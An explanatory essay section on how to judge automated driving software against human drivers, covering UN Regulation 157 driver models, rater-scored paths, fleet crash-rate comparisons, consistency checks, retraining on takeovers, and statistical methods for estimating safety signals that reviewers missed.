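### The "competent and careful" driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators need a similar standard to decide which crashes an automated car should have prevented. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on highways. Its 2023 text requires them to reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could, and includes two mathematical models of such a driver as guidance.

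When another car cuts in, the first model starts to react once that car is more than 0.375 meters from the center of its own lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 seconds. The model brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding.

The fixed delay is a problem when the other car moves sideways quickly. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 meters wide and the other car is 1.8 meters wide, so it crosses the line after moving 0.85 meters sideways. If it drifts at 0.5 meters per second, it is about 10 centimeters over the line when the 1.15 seconds end. At 1.5 meters per second, it is 1.25 meters over.

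The second model continuously estimates how dangerous the situation is and brakes in proportion, at up to 4 m/s² for a mild risk and up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each case, another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the recording and let each model respond instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash.

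| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the driver | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed in three cases that ordinary drivers had handled. In all three, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast. The ordinary drivers were probably not especially careful, since two-thirds were under 35. The second model avoided every crash but often reacted to small movements that a competent driver would ignore. In one case, it braked for a car two lanes away.

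A regulator using the first model could excuse software for a crash that most people would have avoided, while one using the second could hold software responsible for a crash that even a careful person could not have prevented. In silent running, needless braking by the software would also match the second model's behavior. Olleja and colleagues recommend checking such models against both crashes and near-crashes, and comparing when the models brake as well as whether they crash.

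### Paths that raters prefer

Driver models are less useful when no crash is imminent, such as when deciding how best to pass a stopped bus. Waymo's 2025 collection of unusual driving scenes uses people's preferences instead. Trained raters score three possible paths out of ten, and driving software gets the score of whichever path it follows closely.

The recorded path has no special status in this process. A rater first finds the moment when the car has to make a decision. A prediction model then generates up to 64 possible paths, and a filtering step usually leaves fewer than 12. Raters choose three of these to score, including at least one good path and usually some worse ones. The recordings include some driving by Waymo's software, so the recorded path isn't always a person's.

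*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recorded driving averaged 8.13 across the 479 scenes with published ratings, on a scale that effectively runs from 4 to 10. The paper's own driving model averaged 8.12. The two may have lost points in different scenes, so a team looking for safety signals would need the scores for each scene, especially those where one scored well and the other badly.

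An average of 8.13 doesn't prove that the recorded drivers made mistakes, because a path can also lose points for being too far from any path the raters scored. Outside the permitted distance, the score falls quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^(*d* − 1)

Here *d* is the distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. If the software's path is 20% beyond the limit, a rating of 10 becomes 6.3. At 40% beyond the limit, it becomes 4, the lowest possible score. A sensible path that the raters never considered can therefore score as badly as one that leads into a wall.

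The minimum score also hides differences between bad paths. Software gets a 4 whether it closely follows a path rated 1 or a path rated 3. This matters little for ranking generally competent systems, but a safety team would want the original ratings.

Raters also see how other road users moved after the decision. This helps them spot a collision, but as in any recording, those road users were reacting to what the car actually did. Knowing what happened next can also bias the raters' judgment, as it does in expert reviews of medical cases.

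### Comparing whole groups of drivers

Another approach is to compare how often the software and people crash over millions of miles. Tesla publishes such a comparison for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives the car while a person watches and can take over. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European regulators, cars using the software had fewer major collisions than Teslas that people drove themselves with safety features such as automatic braking switched on. The reduction was 69% on main roads outside the highway network, 50% on urban connecting roads and 40% on local streets.

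Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes differences between makes of car, and comparing crash rates separately for each type of road also helps. Suppose people and software both crash 0.5 times per million miles on highways and twice per million miles in cities. If people drive half their miles on each, their overall rate is 1.25. If 80% of the software's miles are on highways, its overall rate is 0.8. The software looks 36% safer even though it is no safer on either type of road.

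The same distortion can occur within one type of road. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide figures don't account for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. If people switch the software off in heavy rain or before a difficult merge, the hardest miles count as manual driving. Drivers who choose to use the software may also be more or less careful than those who don't.

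These figures also measure the software and its supervisor together. If the software heads for a parked car and the person takes over in time, there is no collision to count. The collision rate can therefore be low even if the human was right in many disagreements.

Comparing Tesla's cars with the whole country is harder still. To estimate an American average for major collisions, Tesla uses federal data on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. These data don't separate highways from other roads in a comparable way, so Tesla splits the national rate between them using the pattern in its own manually driven cars. It also cites a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Unreported crashes make human drivers look safer than they are, so not all the errors in this comparison favor the software.

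A fairer test gives the software the same situations that people faced. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a way to choose them. The researchers randomly selected about 300,000 short segments, covering some 31,000 miles, from 33 million miles of driving recorded in the same national study that supplied the near-crashes above. They weighted safety-critical moments differently from everyday driving. They then reduced the segments to a small set of representative test cases and compared automated driving with the human average on them.

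Feng Guo, who helped lead the work, notes that companies choose relatively safe places to launch automated cars, which biases comparisons based on their early records. Testing automated cars and human drivers on the same cases reduces this bias. But the cases come from human driving, so a moment counts as dangerous if it was dangerous for a person. A small set of cases could easily leave out situations that are difficult only for software, which might, for example, brake sharply for a shadow on an empty road.

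Even a perfectly fair comparison of crash rates can't show who was right in a particular disagreement. Software that causes half as many crashes as people overall could still be much worse than them at detecting cyclists at night, and the overall rate doesn't show whether a given disagreement reflects such a weakness. Most disagreements also end without a crash, whoever was right. Waymo's cars, for example, entered freeway closures without adding to its crash figures.

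Using other drivers as the standard can also make their bad habits acceptable. In the same evidence, Tesla asks to let its software exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match surrounding traffic. Tesla examined 708 samples in which the software had done so. It reports that in 98% of the high-speed cases, the software drove no faster than the median speed of nearby traffic, so a comparison with other drivers would treat its speeding as normal.

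### Checks that need no correct answer

All these standards require some idea of what good driving looks like. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for errors without knowing the correct answers. They asked an AI related questions and checked whether its answers could all be true. If it gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain, a tester can tell today that at least one answer is wrong.

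Each check relies on a rule that when inputs are related in a certain way, their correct answers must also be related in a certain way. If an AI's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong. The researchers applied these checks to the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person, and to two language models from OpenAI.

| Task | What should hold | Share of cases with a clear violation |
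|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning | 0.6% |
| Chess | Playing the only legal move doesn't change who is winning | 0.05% |
| Forecasts by GPT-4 | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% |
| Forecasts by GPT-4 | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 12.5% |
| Forecasts by GPT-4 | Quantities such as sports records move only in the possible direction | 16.0% |
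| Forecasts by GPT-4 | Two ways of calculating the chance of two events together agree | 58.8% |
| Bail decisions by GPT-3.5 | A worse criminal record doesn't turn a refusal into an approval | 5% |

For chess, a clear violation means a difference of more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). For forecasts, it means an inconsistency above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Newer language models would probably do much better, but the chess results show that even superhuman systems can fail simple checks. Rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69%.

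More computing power reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. An algorithm that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many severe failures as random search did, so a low failure rate in random tests can be misleading.

Consistency checks are useful when outcomes are missing, as they are for defendants a judge jails. If an AI refuses a defendant bail but approves it after someone adds a crime to the defendant's record, at least one of the decisions is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

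Passing a check proves very little, since a forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance satisfies the rule about opposites and knows nothing about the future. Training an AI to pass one check also may not help with others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, clear violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations from rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

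In driving, engineers could add a pedestrian at the curb to a recorded scene and check that the software doesn't speed up, though software that ignores pedestrians would also pass. Many driving rules also have exceptions. A car that brakes for an obstacle 30 meters ahead should usually brake for one at 10 meters too, but by then swerving may be safer. A violation is therefore a reason to review the case rather than proof of an error. In 2025, Rivera and colleagues used another check of this kind, with mirrored lidar scenes, to choose training data.

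The main advantage of these checks for silent running is that they can also catch mistakes the driver and the software share. If both overlook a cyclist in the glare but the software detects the cyclist in a slightly darkened copy of the image, its two answers conflict, and the car can record the case. The check still misses the mistake if the software overlooks the cyclist in both versions.

| Situation | Most useful standard | What it can miss |
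|---|---|---|
| A clear legal or safety limit applies, such as a marked closure | A fixed rule | Emergencies in which breaking the rule is safer |
| Another road user suddenly creates a danger | A model of an attentive driver | Driving too fast or too close beforehand |
| A regulator must decide whether a highway crash was preventable | A driver model checked against real crashes and near-crashes | Situations unlike those used to check it |
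| Several paths are reasonable | Paths scored by raters | Good paths that nobody scored |
| A company wants to know whether its software is safer overall | Crash rates on matched roads and in matched conditions | Who was right in a particular case, and rare weaknesses |
| Nobody knows the right answer, or the human and the AI may share a mistake | Consistency checks | Answers that are consistently wrong |

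## Retraining on the findings and measuring what was missed

Once reviewers confirm a safety signal, the team has to fix the fault behind it, which usually takes more than adding one clip to the training data.

1. Find similar cases, either in stored logs or by having the fleet look for them.
2. Label them.
3. Set some aside as a permanent test that every later version has to pass.
4. Retrain the model on the rest.
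5. Run the new version silently to see whether the fault is gone and whether new ones have appeared.

The test cases should come from different drives than the training cases, or the model could pass by memorizing a street. They should also include counterexamples. If the software misses cyclists in glare, a new version that brakes whenever there is glare would pass a test containing only cyclists in glare, but it would fail if the test also included glare on an empty road.

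### Tesla's account of its loop

Andrej Karpathy described a loop like this at a conference in 2021, when Tesla wanted a vision network that judged distance and speed well enough to replace the radar in its cars. According to Dynamically Typed, engineers had written 221 triggers, which are rules that tell a car when to save data. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that some triggers fired when the camera and the radar gave inconsistent results, and others when a car entered or left a tunnel. Developing the triggers took four months.

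In each round, the new network ran silently in customers' cars, and Tesla compared its output with the older network, the radar and the driver's behavior. Engineers then adjusted the triggers, turned wrong predictions into permanent tests, added similar examples to the training data and retrained the network. After seven rounds, the dataset held one million ten-second clips with six billion labeled objects.

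People could not have labeled that many objects by hand. Tesla used networks that were too large and slow to run in a car but could look at later frames. If a truck disappears in a cloud of dust, for example, those frames help show where it was. Radar data and human reviewers provided further checks, though Karpathy didn't say how much of the work people did. He doubted that software could invent the triggers, because someone has to realize that a tunnel entrance might be a problem.

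Tesla had already used its fleet to find more examples of a known problem. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Autopilot struggled with stop signs partly hidden by leaves. Engineers trained a detector on the examples they had and sent it to the cars, which returned tens of thousands more. This method works well for a known fault but doesn't reveal unknown ones.

All of this comes from the company's own accounts, which don't include how many faults each round removed. The network measured the car's surroundings rather than deciding how to drive, so the seven rounds are weak evidence that the loop improves driving decisions.

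Tesla has since moved to a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and acceleration. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, said that Tesla still collects data by using triggers and comparing the model's predictions with what happened. According to 2026 release notes reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, difficult examples from the fleet improved the handling of traffic lights.

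The permanent tests have changed too. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy showed a clip in which the car came too close to a person walking a dog at night and the driver intervened. When Tesla replayed the scene with newer software in a simulator that generates the camera images, the car left more room. However, Tesla trains the simulator on the same data as the driving software. If that data contains few people walking dogs at night, the simulator may get their behavior wrong in the same scenes that the software handles badly.

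### When fewer disagreements mean worse driving

Judging a new version by whether it disagrees with people less often can be badly misleading. In the earlier example, people are wrong on 5% of decisions, the AI is wrong on 1%, and their errors are independent. The table compares two possible updates to that AI, per 100,000 decisions.

| Version | Disagreements | AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 5,900 | 1,000 |
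| Corrects half the cases in which only the AI was wrong | 5,425 | 525 |
| Copies the human in half of all disagreements | 2,950 | 3,000 |

The first update nearly halves the AI's errors but reduces disagreements by only 8%. The second halves disagreements but triples the errors. A team that tracked only the disagreement rate would wrongly choose the second update.

Real driving models can also improve while moving away from recorded behavior. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) retrained a model and raised its success rate on simulated routes from 25.4% to 40.8%. The model's average distance from recorded driving rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 meters.

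The disagreement rate can also fall because the fleet drove on easier roads that month. Running the old and new versions on the same recordings removes this problem, and reviewers can then look at the cases where they differ. If the new version fixes 40 cases and breaks 20, the team should examine the 20 closely before accepting the update.

### Training on takeovers

When a person supervises driving software, each takeover records a disagreement that they considered serious enough to act on. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 segments of real driving around takeovers in Chinese cities. A model that copies these recordings directly may learn to react late, because drivers often do. It can also learn to avoid a good maneuver, because drivers sometimes take over when the software was doing nothing wrong.

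The researchers therefore generated alternative paths for the six seconds before each takeover. Some made the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and others varied the model's own plans. A second network scored the alternatives, and the researchers replaced the recorded path only when an alternative scored clearly higher, which happened about a third of the time.

They tested the results in simulations built from other takeovers. The table converts their published success rates into numbers of scenarios.

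| Situation | Scenarios | Original model | Trained to copy the recordings | Trained on improved paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.9%) | 442 (75.3%) | 479 (81.6%) |

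Copying the recordings helped overall but made the model slightly worse at handling cut-ins (by five scenarios) and at passing obstacles (by one). Those losses are small enough that they could be due to chance. The improved paths' overall advantage of 37 scenarios is more convincing. But the other vehicles in the simulation followed their recorded paths and didn't react to the software. Every scenario also came from a takeover, so the test can't show whether ordinary driving got worse.

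Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Mistakes* that too much training on takeovers can be harmful. Working in a simulator, they mixed takeover data with the original training data in different proportions. The model drove best when takeovers made up 20% of the mix and worst when it trained only on takeovers, probably because it began to forget ordinary driving. After three rounds at 20%, its success rate had risen from 64.8% to 73.7%.

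In both simulator studies, the "driver" who took over was a program with perfect knowledge of the simulated traffic. Liu and colleagues could therefore treat its action as better than the model's in every takeover. When Ren and colleagues trained their scoring network on a similar assumption about real drivers, the success rate was 76.3%, compared with 81.4% for their own method. Real takeovers are useful for training, but a team still has to judge whether the driver was right and whether the correction came in time.

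### Checking a random sample of the rest

Retraining fixes only the faults that reviewers found. In the earlier review-queue example, a fleet records 10,000 disagreements a day and reviewers examine the 100 that rank highest. To estimate what the other 9,900 contain, the team can draw an audit sample, a set of cases chosen at random rather than by score.

Suppose reviewers examine 300 of the 9,900 cases and find no safety signals. If 1% of the cases were signals, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked. But 1% of 9,900 is 99, so the team could still have missed far more signals than the 12 that reviewers found at the top of the queue.

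In that example, the ranking had missed eight signals. A random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would need to sample about 3,100 cases. An audit sample can rule out a large failure of the ranking, but it is a poor way to find a few rare signals.

The same rule applies to road tests. OpenDriveLab's *World Engine*, a system that retrains driving software on dangerous variations of real scenes, reports a 200-kilometer test in Shanghai without a disengagement. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the disengagement rate is below about one per 67 kilometers.

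Related cases provide even less evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a formula for the effective size of a sample:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of cases, *m* is the number in each related group, and ρ measures how similar the cases in a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 300 disagreements came from 30 drives, ten from each, and ρ were 0.5, they would count as about 55 independent cases. The limit would then be roughly 5.5% rather than 1%.

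The sample should also include cases where the AI and the human agreed, because a mistake they share shows up as agreement. Cars that save only disagreements would also have to save some random moments.

### Comparing two searches

A team can also estimate how many signals it missed by searching the same log in two different ways. Suppose a committee of models leads reviewers to 40 signals, a separate search for near-collisions leads to 30, and 12 appear in both. The second search found 12 of the first search's 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all signals, its 30 finds imply a total of 100:

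estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together, the searches found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different signals, which leaves an estimated 42 unseen. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects remain in a program after inspection. The paper also gives a version that works better with small counts, (40 + 1) × (30 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1, which gives a total of about 97.

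The method assumes the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the same obvious cases, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. With 20 cases in common instead of 12, the estimated total would be 60. Signals that neither search can detect don't affect the calculation, so the estimate would still be 100 even if there were another 100 of them.

Mistakes by reviewers can instead make the estimate too high. If six of the second search's 30 finds were false alarms that reviewers had wrongly confirmed, the correct calculation would be 40 × 24 / 12 = 80. The team should therefore use searches that work as differently as possible, and recheck confirmed cases before counting them.

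### Planting known cases

A third method tests the whole process by mixing known safety signals into the incoming cases. Suppose a team plants 50. The ranking sends 35 of them to reviewers, who recognize 28. The ranking's recall is 70%, the reviewers catch 80% of what they receive, and the process as a whole finds 56%. If reviewers also found 12 real signals, the estimated total number of real signals is 12 / 0.56, or about 21.

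Unlike the other two methods, this one shows where signals get lost. If the ranking has a low score, the scoring needs improvement, and if reviewers have a low score, they need better instructions or second opinions. The reviewers' score also helps interpret a clean audit sample. If reviewers recognize only 80% of signals, the 1% limit from 300 clean reviews rises to about 1.25%.

However, teams can plant only the kinds of danger they already know about, which are probably easier to find than unknown ones. The planted cases must also be absent from the ranking's training data, and reviewers shouldn't be able to tell them apart from real ones. Afterward, the team has to remove the planted cases from its counts.

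### When to stop reviewing

Lawyers and medical researchers have the same problem when they search large collections of documents. Many of their rules for when to stop searching use a recall target, such as finding 95% of the relevant documents. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping once the reviewers have answered their question, and *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also weighs the cost of further review against its value for the decision.

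How much evidence a safety team needs depends on the decision. One confirmed case of software driving toward a pedestrian may be enough to postpone a release, and finding 95% of similar cases first would waste time. Deciding that the software is ready takes far more evidence because the team has to rule out many dangers.

The team should choose the size of its audit sample in advance. Suppose the true rate of missed signals is 1%, and the team will approve the software after 300 clean reviews. One audit has about a 5% chance of being clean by luck. If the team fixes nothing and draws a new sample after each failed audit, the chance of a clean audit within five tries is about 22%. After retraining, the team needs a fresh sample because the old one came from the previous version of the software.

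### What silent running can show before release

Silent running can show whether the software works with real inputs and whether an update has introduced new faults. But it tests the software's first response to a hazard much better than its later ones, so good results justify moving on to simulation and supervised use, but not release.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before major changes, such as expanding to a new area. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that some problems appear only when nobody is supervising the car, because people may unconsciously smooth over unusual situations. This is plausible, though Waymo has a commercial interest in saying it, since its rivals rely more on supervised driving. A person at the wheel may slow down early enough that the difficult situation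 never develops, so the software running silently would never encounter it.

### After the AI takes over

Silent running works because people are still doing the job. When the AI takes over, it no longer has a stream of independent human decisions to compare with its own. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company once relied heavily on manual driving data but now has far more data from driverless cars.

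Waymo uses another AI, the Critic, to search driving logs for poor decisions. Engineers generate better alternatives, retrain the driving software and test it in a simulator, where the Critic checks the result. The company warns that without a good critic, the software would risk "grading its own homework." But Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic on the same underlying model, so they are more likely to share errors. Separate checks against traffic laws and physical limits, along with complaints from riders and residents, depend less on that model.

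There are three main substitutes for the lost human comparison.

| Substitute | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers by a supervisor | Situations that worried a person enough to act | Supervisors miss things, and driverless cars have none |
| An older model run silently | Every decision | It may share the new model's mistakes |
| People who decide on a sample without seeing the AI's choice | A small share of decisions | It takes a lot of work and rarely catches uncommon faults |

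A takeover is useful evidence, but its absence doesn't mean the supervisor would have made the same choice as the software. They may have been distracted or trusted it too much.

An older model is cheap to run and good at exposing faults introduced by an update. Suppose the new model is wrong on 1,000 of 100,000 decisions and the old one on 2,000, with 800 errors in common. The two disagree on 1,400 decisions, and the new model is wrong in 200 of them. Reviewers could find those 200 errors with far less work by checking the disagreements than by checking cases at random. But the 800 shared errors produce no disagreement, whereas a human whose errors were independent of the new model's would expose about 95% of its mistakes.

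Having people decide without seeing the AI's choice comes closest to the original comparison. A hospital could have a radiologist read a random 1% of scans before the AI's result appears. If the AI read 100,000 scans a year and got 100 of them wrong, the sample would include only about one of those errors. It would therefore be more useful for estimating the overall disagreement rate than for finding particular faults. To find more faults, the hospital could also select scans on which the old and new models differ, as long as it recorded each scan's chance of selection and corrected for it.

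This is harder in driving, where raters can only judge recordings. A carmaker could keep some cars under human control and run each new version of the driving software silently in them. A gradual release makes this possible without extra drivers, much as the Nairobi clinics gave AI Consult to half their clinicians and logged its hidden alerts for the rest. The comparison lasts as long as some people still do the job without the AI's help.
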